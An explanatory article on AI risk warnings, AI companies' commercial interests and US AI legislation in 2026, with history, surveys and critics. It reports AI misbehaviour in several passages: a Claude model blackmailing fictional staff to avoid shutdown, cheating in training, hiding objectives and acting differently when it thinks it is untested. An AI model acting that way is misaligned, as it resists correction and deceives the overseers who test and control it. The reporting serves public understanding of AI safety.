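# AI risk warnings, the commercial interests of AI developers, and the agendas of lawmakers

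## Who warns, who builds and who legislates

Expert warnings about artificial intelligence (AI) are public statements by researchers, engineers or executives in the field that AI may cause grave harm. Many of the most prominent warnings come from people who run, work for or have left the companies that build the most capable systems. Those companies also sell the systems, raise money on the promise of better ones, and lobby over the laws that would govern them. People disagree about how far lawmakers and the public should trust such warnings, especially in the United States, where most of the leading companies have their headquarters.

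On November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), an outline for a law on advanced AI. It proposes that developers assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access close to an employee's. It would also limit how fast developers can use AI to build better AI, and it includes provisions for pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, a column by VandeHei and Allen (2026), gives more specific terms, including a wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a new model to develop the next one, and government authority to block training or releases.

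Anthropic was meanwhile preparing its own next model. It had delayed pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from vast amounts of text, by at least six weeks, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). The company wanted the time mainly to protect the model against theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably the model does what its makers intend. But Amodei calls a halt to AI development "infeasible and undesirable", and Anthropic's self-imposed waiting period is an experimental 14 days. Eleven days before the essay, Anthropic had raised a record $81.3 billion in its initial public offering, according to *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (CBS News, 2026).

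David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, dismissed the plan as a bid for rules that large companies can afford but startups cannot. VandeHei and Allen took it as an admission that AI developers do not trust themselves or each other, and suggested believing them. Both readings fit the facts so far, and the essay alone is not enough to decide between them.

### The companies and their money

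A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The United States has only a few: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic; Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini and belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet; Meta; and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, now part of SpaceX. Microsoft, long OpenAI's main backer, also trains its own models. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek matter politically too, because a standard objection to any American slowdown is that the United States would lose to China. Amodei rejects a halt partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

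Frontier developers earn money from subscriptions and from businesses that pay by usage. Google and Meta can also fund AI from advertising revenue, while OpenAI and Anthropic have needed enormous amounts of outside funding. Anthropic offered its shares at $83 and closed its first day of trading at $97.17, for a market value of roughly $1.75 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). OpenAI has held off on a public share sale. In October it was seeking $30 billion from investors at a valuation of up to $1.4 trillion, according to Dina's *OpenAI valuation could reach $1.4tn in a $30bn bridge round* (2026).

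Much of this money will go on computing power. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the industry closely, reviews Anthropic's S-1, the registration document a US company files before first selling shares. Mowshowitz counts about $131 billion on hand and roughly $800 billion in computing commitments. Even counting all the proceeds of the share sale, Anthropic has promised several times what it holds, and it can pay only if revenue keeps growing fast. A long gap between models would put that growth at risk.

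Commercial interests can also favor slowing down, because a company in the lead has less to fear from a common limit on the pace of development than one trying to catch up. Dave Karpf, a scholar of political communication, points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race it wants to slow. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to leaving the pace of AI in Amodei's hands even if his concern is genuine.

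Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), so it must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and its stated public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect a majority of the board. The seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, through a single special share. Outside shareholders therefore cannot simply order the company to drop its caution. They can still sell their shares, though, and a falling share price reduces the wealth of everyone the company pays in stock.

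### What the warnings are about

Four harms come up repeatedly. Amodei's September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, lists all four and adds that a commercial race can make them worse.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. For example, a model that writes a company's software might plant a flaw that frees later models from their restrictions. In a cyberattack, criminals might use a model to find an unknown hole in a hospital's network and write the program that exploits it. The fear about biological weapons is that someone without laboratory training could follow a model's instructions and grow a dangerous virus. Job loss is the most familiar of the four risks, as when an insurer stops hiring claims clerks because AI handles the claims.

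Catastrophic risk means very large harm from AI, up to human extinction, through misuse or loss of control. It usually excludes job loss. This distinction matters in politics, since a lawmaker can support an AI bill because of jobs without considering extinction.

The evidence for these harms is uneven. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) summarizes the company's risk disclosures, which say that AI-assisted cyberattacks have already happened and that biological misuse could do even greater harm. On loss of control, Anthropic reports that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that this may make alignment harder to measure. Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. This is a personal judgment, since there are no past cases from which to calculate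 it.

### Who gives the warnings

It helps to know what a speaker can see and what the speaker has at stake.

Current executives know the most about what unreleased models can do, what went wrong in testing and when the next training run starts. They also have the most money at stake. A warning can make a company look responsible and help bring about rules that hurt rivals more, but it can also scare customers and lead to rules that hurt the company itself. Anthropic has already faced consequences for taking a political position. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using its technology, after the company refused to allow uses that included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. According to Nolan, Anthropic told investors in its S-1 that the continuing dispute could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases.

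Employees see much of the same evidence, and they have jobs and often shares to lose. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a letter in July 2026 asking the US government for tools to slow AI if needed. Signing with a thousand colleagues is safer than speaking alone, so the letter is better evidence of how widespread the worry is than of what any one signer would give up for it. Former employees can talk more freely, within any confidentiality terms they signed, but their inside knowledge ends when they leave and quickly becomes outdated. Some still own shares, and some found a rival company or an advocacy group, which gives them new interests.

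Academic researchers can judge published methods and test public models, and their salaries do not usually depend on selling AI, though some take industry funding or have books to sell. Their weakness is limited access to information inside AI companies. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he did not think an earlier Anthropic proposal for a coordinated slowdown was genuine (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*). As evidence he cited Amodei's blog posts, which are a fair basis for doubt but are available to anyone.

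Campaigners often know more about legislatures than about models. In September 2026, Brad Carson, a former congressman who campaigns for AI regulation, based the headline of a commentary on what the companies say: *The people building the most powerful AI are telling us to slow down* (Carson, 2026). Campaigners need donations and attention, which gives them a reason to keep people alarmed, and those who campaign against regulation have funders too. Because campaigners get their technical claims from insiders, a warning repeated by ten people may be only one piece of evidence.

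### From warning to law

In the usual account of how warnings affect policy, an expert gives a warning, public opinion shifts, lawmakers take up the issue, and a legislature passes a law. Commercial interests can influence every step.

Commercial interests first affect how a warning is worded. Nolan found it striking that Anthropic told investors in its S-1 that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mowshowitz compared the filing with Amodei's public essays and thought Anthropic had played down the danger to sound like a normal company. Both are probably right, since the warning is startling by Wall Street's standards but milder than what Anthropic usually says.

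Public concern about AI is easily confused with its salience. Concern is how worried people say they are when a survey asks them, while salience is how much the issue weighs with them when nobody prompts them, for instance in how they vote. If a woman tells a pollster that AI frightens her but chooses a senator based on grocery prices, AI is an issue of high concern and low salience for her. Companies can influence both through advertising and publicity. A company's warning about its own AI may itself be publicity, since calling a product dangerously powerful also tells customers that it is powerful. When Amodei called in June 2026 for government power to block dangerous models, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted accusations that the warning was publicity.

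The legislative agenda is the set of issues to which lawmakers give serious attention. An issue can be on the agenda without any change in the law, as when a committee holds five hearings on AI and no bill follows. Companies have an advantage in influencing the agenda because they can afford lobbyists to brief congressional staff and because committees want their executives as witnesses. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, testified before the Senate Judiciary Committee as early as July 2023.

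Commercial interests can also shape the text of a bill. Regulatory capture occurs when regulation is shaped to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. If a law required every developer to buy a $10 million safety audit, a trillion-dollar company could easily pay for it, but a startup with twenty staff would close. Sacks makes this objection to Amodei's plan, arguing that big developers can absorb the fixed costs and the many makers of small custom models cannot. VandeHei and Allen note the reply from safety advocates, who have long said that smaller models carry their own risks, especially those that anyone can download and alter. A rule can help large companies and still protect the public, so a company's gain from a rule does not show that the rule is bad.

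The four steps don't have to happen in order. Executives read polls, and may warn because the public is already worried. Warnings can also go directly to officials rather than through the public, and they can lead to something short of law. On September 29, 2026, the leading developers signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves, and by early December there was still no new statute.

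### How a bill advances, and why states act too

In Congress, a member of the House or the Senate introduces a bill and the chamber's leadership sends it to a committee, which most bills never leave. If the chair wants to advance a bill, the committee may hold hearings. It then amends the text in a session called a markup and votes on whether to send it to the full chamber, or "floor". The majority leadership decides whether to bring the bill to the floor. A bill needs a simple majority to pass the House, but in the Senate most bills first need 60 of the 100 senators to vote to end debate. Both chambers must pass the same text, which becomes law if the president signs it or if two thirds of each chamber votes to override a veto. Sponsors of a stalled bill often try to attach it to one that has to pass, such as the annual defense bill.

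This process favors a bill's opponents, who need to win at only one stage to stop it. Any AI bill that Congress has not passed by January 3, 2027, when the current two-year Congress ends, will expire, and its sponsors will have to start again with the members elected in November.

State legislatures have moved sooner. The US Constitution leaves states broad power to protect their residents, and one party often controls both chambers and the governor's office. *Assessing the State of AI Policy* (DeFranco and Biersmith, 2024) records AI bills or resolutions in seventeen states in 2022. These early efforts had little to do with catastrophe. Colorado set up a task force on facial recognition, and a Michigan bill would have required a review of the state unemployment agency's algorithms. California went further in 2025 with SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish their safety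 frameworks.

If states regulate AI separately, companies could face fifty different sets of rules. Congress could prevent this through preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. But if it passed a weak safety law that preempted the states, California could no longer enforce a stricter one. A developer that wanted only to lighten its own burden would ask for such a law, but Lotz quotes Amodei's position that a federal bill should be "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas.

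### Why lawmakers need outside experts

DeFranco and Biersmith say most policymakers lack the technical knowledge to tell whether a new AI technology is safe or needs oversight, and so must depend on expert opinion. Congress once had its own advisers for such questions, the Office of Technology Assessment, but defunded it in 1995.

DeFranco and Biersmith also argue that the science should come before the rules. Their example is the early railway, when some people thought the speed of trains could cause mental unrest and regulators considered six-foot walls along the tracks. Their caution is reasonable where early mistakes are small enough to learn from. People who fear loss of control deny that AI is such a case, and they add that the science is moving faster than any legislature. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the slow-talking tree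 in *The Lord of the Rings*.

AI companies hold the best evidence about what their models can do. In June 2026, OpenAI argued that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must determine the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). But a government that has never seen the models it sets rules for has to rely on what others say about them. Outsiders can sometimes check these claims. When Anthropic disclosed on November 30 that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards, cryptographers could examine the attack, and experts noted that it would take impractical amounts of computing power. Outsiders cannot check another report from that month, repeated by VandeHei and Allen, that many staff at OpenAI and Anthropic think their strongest in-house models are now too dangerous to release. Embedded evaluators are meant to make such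 checks possible, and so far they work inside Anthropic because the company chose to let them in.

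## How warnings about AI moved from outside critics to company executives

The first people to warn about intelligent machines had no AI company to promote or protect. One of them was Alan Turing, the British mathematician whose theory underlies the modern computer. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for a BBC radio discussion program, he argued that machines able to learn would before long surpass human minds, because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He said people should eventually "expect the machines to take control". Turing was partly teasing intellectuals who feared for their own jobs, according to *Irony with a Point*, a scholarly study of the talk. He also considered such machines a "remote" prospect, though "not astronomically remote", according to *Mocking AI Panic*.

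Norbert Wiener, a mathematics professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), made a more careful case in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He started from checkers programs that learned from their past games and could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play. He saw two dangers in such machines. They work faster than people can follow, so an operator may learn too late that a machine needed switching off. And the goal someone gives a machine may differ from what that person wants. If the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum output, unsold bottles may bankrupt him before he learns he should have stopped six months earlier. A machine that learned war from a war game might win on points at the cost of the country. Wiener advised making sure, before starting such a machine, that its goal is what people want and not "a colorful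 imitation of it". AI researchers now call the difficulty of ensuring this the alignment problem.

I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken codes with Turing during the war, added the idea of runaway improvement in 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than people at every such activity could design a better machine, which could then design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He held research posts at Trinity College, Oxford, and the Atlas Computer Laboratory at the time, according to History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*. People often quote Good's conclusion that such a machine would be the last invention humanity need ever make, but leave out his condition that it be docile enough to tell people how to control it. The novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge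 included the condition.

I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. James Barrat reports in *Our Final Invention* (2013) that Good later suspected the word "survival" should be "extinction".

Bill Joy, cofounder and chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, was the first prominent industry insider to give such a warning. In *Why the future doesn’t need us*, Joy (2000) dated his unease to a 1998 conversation with the inventor Ray Kurzweil. He argued that nuclear weapons require rare materials and large facilities, but genetics, nanotechnology and robotics might require only knowledge, which would put mass destruction within reach of individuals. He proposed "relinquishment", meaning limits on the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge, and cited the unilateral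 US decision to give up biological weapons as a precedent.

Most industry leaders politely dismissed Joy's idea, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech Patriarch Sees Need to Keep Robotic, Genetic Genies in Bottle*. But Sun's chief executive, Scott McNealy, said the subject deserved more thought because of Joy's record of predictions. This was an easy position for McNealy to take because Sun's business did not depend on selling gene technology or self-replicating robots.

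### Bostrom's readers found companies

Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, turned these worries into a systematic argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). A machine far more intelligent than people could have almost any final goal, even a trivial one such as making paperclips. Whatever the goal, staying switched on and acquiring money, computers and raw materials would help to reach it. Bostrom inferred that many intelligent machines would probably take such steps, a claim called instrumental convergence. A machine with no malice might then take power from people because they were in the way.

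Brundage (2015) reviewed Bostrom's book for an academic journal and found it clearer and more rigorous than the earlier literature. Brundage later went to work for OpenAI. Bostrom did not sell AI himself, but his institute soon received a grant funded by a donation from Elon Musk.

Musk recommended Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in August 2014. In February 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the startup investor Y Combinator, also praised it and wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. That December, Altman, Musk and others founded OpenAI. Shane Legg, a cofounder of DeepMind, had publicly expressed the same worry since at least 2011. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Executives came to give these warnings partly because people who already believed them started AI companies. This makes it hard to argue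 that executives invented the danger to sell a product, although they may still find it useful for sales.

In 2014 the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell warned that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history but "might also be the last", as *Mocking AI Panic* records.

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Tegmark had cofounded, published an open letter on research priorities. Its signers wanted more research on making AI "robust and beneficial". They included Hawking, Musk, Russell, DeepMind's founders and Yann LeCun, who then ran Facebook's AI laboratory. Musk gave $10 million for this research, and that summer the institute awarded about $7 million in grants. The letter contained neither the word "extinction" nor any request that companies give something up, which helps to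 explain how people who later disagreed sharply could all sign it.

### The letters of 2023 and after

In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release and shortly after OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published a second letter. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. The letter described an "out-of-control race" to build systems that even their creators could not understand or reliably control. More than 30,000 people signed. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) attributes the letter to "industry leaders" and correctly notes that there was no pause. But the leaders who mattered most, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, did not sign. The signatories included Musk, Russell,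 Apple's cofounder Steve Wozniak and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. Musk was meanwhile setting up his own AI company, xAI, which he announced that July.

Geoffrey Hinton left Google at the start of May after ten years there. He had worked for decades on neural networks, the technique behind today's AI. He told *The New York Times* that he had once thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away, but no longer did. *Taking control*, Miotti's paper for the UK's AI Safety Summit of November 2023, says that Hinton quit to warn about extinction. Hinton himself gave a narrower reason, that he wanted to discuss the dangers without considering the effect on Google, which he thought had acted responsibly. At 75, he also had less to lose by leaving than a younger researcher would have.

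On May 30 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

Individual executives had said alarming things before. Altman, as Miotti notes, had described the bad outcome as "lights out for all of us". Now, for the first time, the heads of the three leading developers had signed the same warning, so politicians could no longer dismiss extinction as a worry of philosophers and film directors. But the statement didn't commit anyone to act. It named no law, limit on training or date, and its signers continued to develop AI.

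Miotti, who runs the campaign group Control AI, treated the signatures as an admission that should lead to a worldwide ban on training large models. The ban would cover any model trained with more than 10^24 computing operations, roughly the scale of ChatGPT at the time, except at a single international laboratory. He also wanted companies to prove a system safe before developing it. Anthropic had just published a policy under which it would test models for dangerous abilities as they grew and add safeguards to match. Miotti objected that this reversed the usual burden of proof, because work could continue until somebody showed that a model was dangerous. He also objected that the company could change the rules itself.

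In June 2024, current and former employees of AI companies published a letter asking for a "right to warn". The next large appeal came in October 2025, when the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that would outperform people at essentially all mental work, until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and strong public support. Hinton, Bengio and Wozniak signed, as did Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, President Trump's former strategist. The chief executives who had signed a 2023 warning did not, and no ban followed.

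Company heads signed the appeals for research and for recognition of the danger, but did not sign either appeal to stop. One explanation is that the appeals they signed required no sacrifice. Another is that they thought, as Amodei argues, that stopping would be a mistake.

### Amodei attaches proposals

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Amodei asked readers to imagine 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing in one country around 2027. He wrote that a national security adviser would worry about what these people wanted, who might misuse them, whether a dictator or company could use them to seize power, how they would affect everyone else's jobs, and what their discoveries would disrupt. Amodei thought AI with comparable abilities could be one or two years away.

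Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, points out that Amodei had raised most of these worries before, though some of the language was starker and some of the dates closer. His discussion of biological weapons draws on Joy, whom he quotes. Trained virologists, who could perhaps make a plague, rarely want to, but AI might give their skill to a disturbed loner who does.

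Amodei also harshly criticized some earlier warners. He wrote that the least sensible voices rose to the top in 2023 and 2024, used language that sounded like religion or science fiction, demanded extreme measures without the evidence for them, and provoked a backlash. He asked for milder measures, namely disclosure laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and controls on exporting advanced chips to authoritarian states. If the chip controls put China a few years behind, he argued, democratic countries could use some of that lead to build AI more carefully. He called stopping or even substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable" because anyone who stopped would be overtaken, and saw a path only to "a slight moderation in AI development".

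Amodei argued that stronger rules should wait for stronger evidence of concrete danger. Five months later, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he said that this evidence now existed. His main example was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with hacking abilities that he said had "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape". The new proposal would require outside testing of any model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft. Anthropic published a draft law alongside the essay and promised substantial money to back it. Axios judged that the ideas went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington.

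Miotti had asked for companies to show that a system was safe before building it. Amodei was still asking for less than that, but he had moved well beyond disclosure. He explained the delay by saying that nobody in 2023 knew how to test for these risks, and that rules written too early target the wrong things. Anthropic had seen this in its own safety policy, where requirements that turn out to matter little can take 95% of the compliance effort. This is a fair defense of waiting, but the case for acting now is weaker than he makes it sound. Mythos was evidence about cyberattacks, while the proposed powers also cover biology and loss of control, where Amodei wrote only that serious risks "may soon follow" or "may not be far behind".

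Reactions to Amodei's January essay were mixed from the start. Quartz described the warning as delivered "from a podium built out of venture capital". Kahn read it as both a sincere call to action and a novella-length piece of marketing, since the steps Anthropic takes against catastrophe also make its models more reliable, which business customers pay for. He noticed how often Amodei credits the "constitution", the document of values Anthropic trains Claude on, which sets Claude apart from its rivals. According to Lawfare, startups doubt that exemptions in AI laws for companies with under $500 million in revenue spare them the cost of compliance.

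### What AI researchers estimate

Executives and famous scientists are a tiny and unusual part of the field. Surveys cover more of it, though most of the people invited do not respond, and those who worry about AI may be more likely to. The results below come from *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* by Julian Michael and colleagues (2022), a survey of people who work on language software, and from two surveys by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. Katja Grace and colleagues reported the second AI Impacts survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024).

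| Survey | Respondents | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, 2022 | 327 in the target group, about 5% of it | Could AI decisions plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as all-out nuclear war? | 36% agreed |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738, or 17% of those invited | Chance that advanced AI's long-run effect is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | Median 5% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778, or about 15% of those invited | Chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent, severe disempowerment | Median 5% |
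| AI Impacts, 2023 | A subset of the same sample | Chance that it does so because people cannot control it | Median 10% |

The last two rows cannot both be right, because extinction through loss of control is one kind of extinction by AI and so can't be more likely than extinction by AI overall. Different respondents saw the two questions, and the wording seems to have affected their answers. People with settled estimates would not double them because a question mentions control. It is safer to conclude that many researchers in 2023 thought the danger was not negligible than to quote 5% or 10% as a measurement.

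The figures have also been misreported. Druzin and colleagues write that over a third of AI researchers foresaw a possible catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war, and that "these respondents" put the chance of extinction at 10% or higher. This combines results from the first and second surveys, which had different respondents and asked different questions.

All these answers are now out of date. When AI Impacts last ran its survey, in October 2023, models could not do a programmer's job. By June 2026, according to Amodei, they were writing most of the code at major AI companies. In a smaller survey, Severin Field (2025) tried to find out why experts disagree. Of 111 AI experts, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea at the center of Bostrom's argument. Many people who know how to build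 AI have evidently not studied the argument that it might be fatal.

### The experts who disagree

Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, with Hinton and Bengio, but rejects their conclusion. He argues that making language models larger will not produce human-level intelligence, because they learn from text, have a poor grasp of the physical world and cannot plan well. *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), which he wrote with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, argues that people seek dominance because they evolved as social animals that had to compete and survive. On this view, intelligence alone does not create such a drive, and engineers need not build one in. LeCun also argues that if future systems do prove dangerous, engineers will make them safe through repeated design and testing, as they did with jet engines.

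LeCun has interests too. He was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, and then started a company on a rival approach to AI.

Amodei argues that a model could acquire an impulse to turn on people from its training data. As he understands LeCun's view, LeCun is among those who think a model could no more turn on people than a robot vacuum cleaner could, because the impulse would have nowhere to come from. But models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, including stories of machines that rebel, and take on humanlike motives and personalities from it. When Anthropic told Claude in a lab experiment that it was about to be shut down, Claude sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled the shutdown. Other companies' models often did the same.

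Critics call such tests entrapment. Amodei's best answer is an experiment that used real training environments, in which Anthropic told Claude not to cheat but left cheating possible. Claude cheated and then began behaving destructively in other ways, as though it had concluded that it was a bad person. Telling Claude that cheating was allowed fixed this. The result is hard to reconcile with the view that bad behavior has no source, though it does not show that a model would try to seize power. Progress since 2023 has also weakened LeCun's first point, at least for work done on a screen.

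The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender ask who gains from talk of extinction. Gebru co-led Google's AI ethics team until a dispute over a paper she and Bender wrote with colleagues on the dangers of large language models. Google said she resigned, but she said it fired her. When the pause letter appeared in March 2023, Gebru, Bender and two coauthors of that paper replied that the phrase "powerful digital minds" exaggerates what the product can do and hides the people who make it. They argued that if the machine is seen as the danger, nobody asks who took the data, who did the low-paid labeling work or who is gaining power, and the builders can present themselves as the only people clever enough to contain it. They added that extinction talk draws attention from harms already happening. UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO’s Technological Adolescence*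 makes a similar objection to Amodei. It argues that he treats the commercial race as a force of nature, when leaders like him choose to run it.

This is a strong point about how companies talk, and it fits Amodei's claim that AI's creation was "probably inevitable" from the invention of the transistor. It is less relevant to whether the danger exists. Turing and Wiener had nothing to sell, and Hinton and Bengio asked for a ban that would hurt the companies. Amodei also addresses corporate power, writing that AI will become too capable to entrust fully to governments or to companies. He rejects the view, popular in his industry, that AI merely needs "better marketing", and says people worry because the risks are real.

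Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, accept that AI will change a great deal but dispute how fast. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products with it, and the slow process of people and organizations changing how they work. Factories took decades to gain much from electricity because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work around it. If AI spreads that slowly, they argue, societies will have time to see problems and respond, and making institutions resilient will do more good than trying to hold back a sudden superintelligence.

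Amodei's own forecasts offer them some support. Early in 2025 he predicted that AI would be writing up to 90% of software code within six to nine months. Kahn found this largely true inside Anthropic by January 2026, but at most other businesses the share was 20% to 40%. Even that share was up from almost nothing three years before, which is fast compared with the adoption of electric motors. Amodei partly agrees with the argument and expects effects on society to trail the technology by a few years. But he argues that a catastrophe could happen without wide adoption, because one person with a capable model and a grudge might be enough for a biological attack.

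In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) criticizes the reasoning behind warnings about loss of control, as formulated by Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who joined Anthropic in 2025. The argument is that by 2070 people will be able to build powerful AI agents and will have strong reasons to, but that safe agents will be much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive. Some unsafe agents would seek power over people, and this power-seeking would grow until humanity lost all control, which would be an existential catastrophe.

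Thorstad questions the inference that an AI would seek power because power would be useful to it. Money would help with many of his own goals, he observes, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Similarly, the usefulness of power does not show that an agent will pursue it, let alone to the point of disempowering everyone. To go that far, the agent would have to care almost nothing about the consequences, and Thorstad finds no good argument that it would care so little.

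The usual examples come from simple systems. One agent, trained to open chests with keys, learned to hoard the keys. Russell imagined a machine that gave every living person tumors so that it could run trials and cure cancer quickly. Thorstad gave Russell's case to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, which refused and explained why the plan was wrong. He argues that a system that understands ordinary morality this well is unlikely to misread an instruction so badly.

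The GPT-4o test is the weak part of the paper. It shows that a model can answer a question correctly, but not what the model would do with real tools and a long task. Amodei reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognized some safety tests as tests, and that a model behaved worse when Anthropic's researchers altered it internally to believe that nobody was testing it.

Amodei largely agrees with Thorstad about the argument that training must produce power-seeking AI. He calls it a vague conceptual argument that its supporters mistake for proof, and he rejects the idea that first principles show that disaster is inevitable, or even probable. His own fear rests on a looser argument that companies keep finding strange behavior they did not intend, that some of it will be persistent and destructive, and that more capable models will do more damage with it.

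Writers on AI risk disagree over how much proof a government needs before it acts. Druzin and colleagues apply the precautionary principle from environmental law, which holds that uncertainty does not excuse inaction when the possible harm is grave and irreversible. They argue that states already have a legal duty to regulate on that basis. Thorstad would answer that a claim as strong as human disempowerment needs an equally strong argument. Amodei wants rules to tighten as evidence comes in, though companies like his hold most of that evidence.

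## Why a company would warn about its own product

Companies rarely volunteer that their products could kill people, but AI companies do. There are three main explanations for this, each with a prominent advocate.

Amodei says he believes the warnings but that no company can fully act on them alone. In his September 2026 essay, he wrote that a company can admit outside evaluators on its own, but that limiting the pace of progress requires the whole industry. Some forms of coordination also need government help because they raise legal problems. He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were so weak that studying their alignment would have been like learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He argues that researchers could now make good use of an extra year or two.

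David Sacks thinks the warnings are a way to get favorable laws. In October 2025, as the White House's AI adviser, he wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He blamed the company for a "frenzy" of state regulation that he said was hurting startups. Jack Clark, the Anthropic cofounder whose post had provoked him, found the attack "perplexing" (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). Sacks isn't neutral either, because he is a venture capitalist, and venture capitalists make money when startups grow.

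Sam Altman's explanation is that such warnings promote the product. In April 2026 Anthropic let only selected organizations use Claude Mythos because of its hacking abilities. Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026) reports that Altman called this "clearly incredible marketing" and compared it to building a bomb and then selling shelters for $100 million. On this view, the warning advertises the model's power to investors and ambitious recruits as well as to customers. Altman sells a competing product, and he himself signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

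The same executive may fear the technology, know that the rule they want would make things harder for rivals, and notice that the warning impresses recruits. Karpf thinks that Amodei means what he says but that his concern "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", since he was not worried enough to delay going public.

### Why a company might not slow down alone

A simple game shows how a company could want a slowdown and still race. Two companies each choose to pace or race. The numbers stand for how good the result is for each company, counting both profit and safety.

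| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company paces** | 3 for each | 1 for the company, 4 for the rival |
| **Company races** | 4 for the company, 1 for the rival | 2 for each |

If the rival paces, the company gets 4 by racing and 3 by pacing. If the rival races, the company gets 2 by racing and 1 by pacing. Racing is better whatever the rival does, so game theory calls it the dominant choice. The rival reasons the same way, so both race and end up with 2 when they could have had 3 by pacing, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

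If a government enforces a fine on any company that races, racing is worth 4 minus the fine against a pacing rival and 2 minus the fine against a racing one. Pacing is worth 3 and 1 in the same cases. Any fine above 1 therefore makes pacing the better choice whatever the rival does, and neither company has to pay it. With a fine below 1, racing remains the better choice. A company that wanted to slow down would therefore have good reason to ask the government for a fine above 1, even though it would be subject to the fine itself.

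Sacks thinks the companies don't need this help. In September 2026 he told Anthropic and OpenAI that they were the frontier and could simply agree not to build superintelligence (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He rejected suspending antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and he rejected any approval process that would replace product liability.

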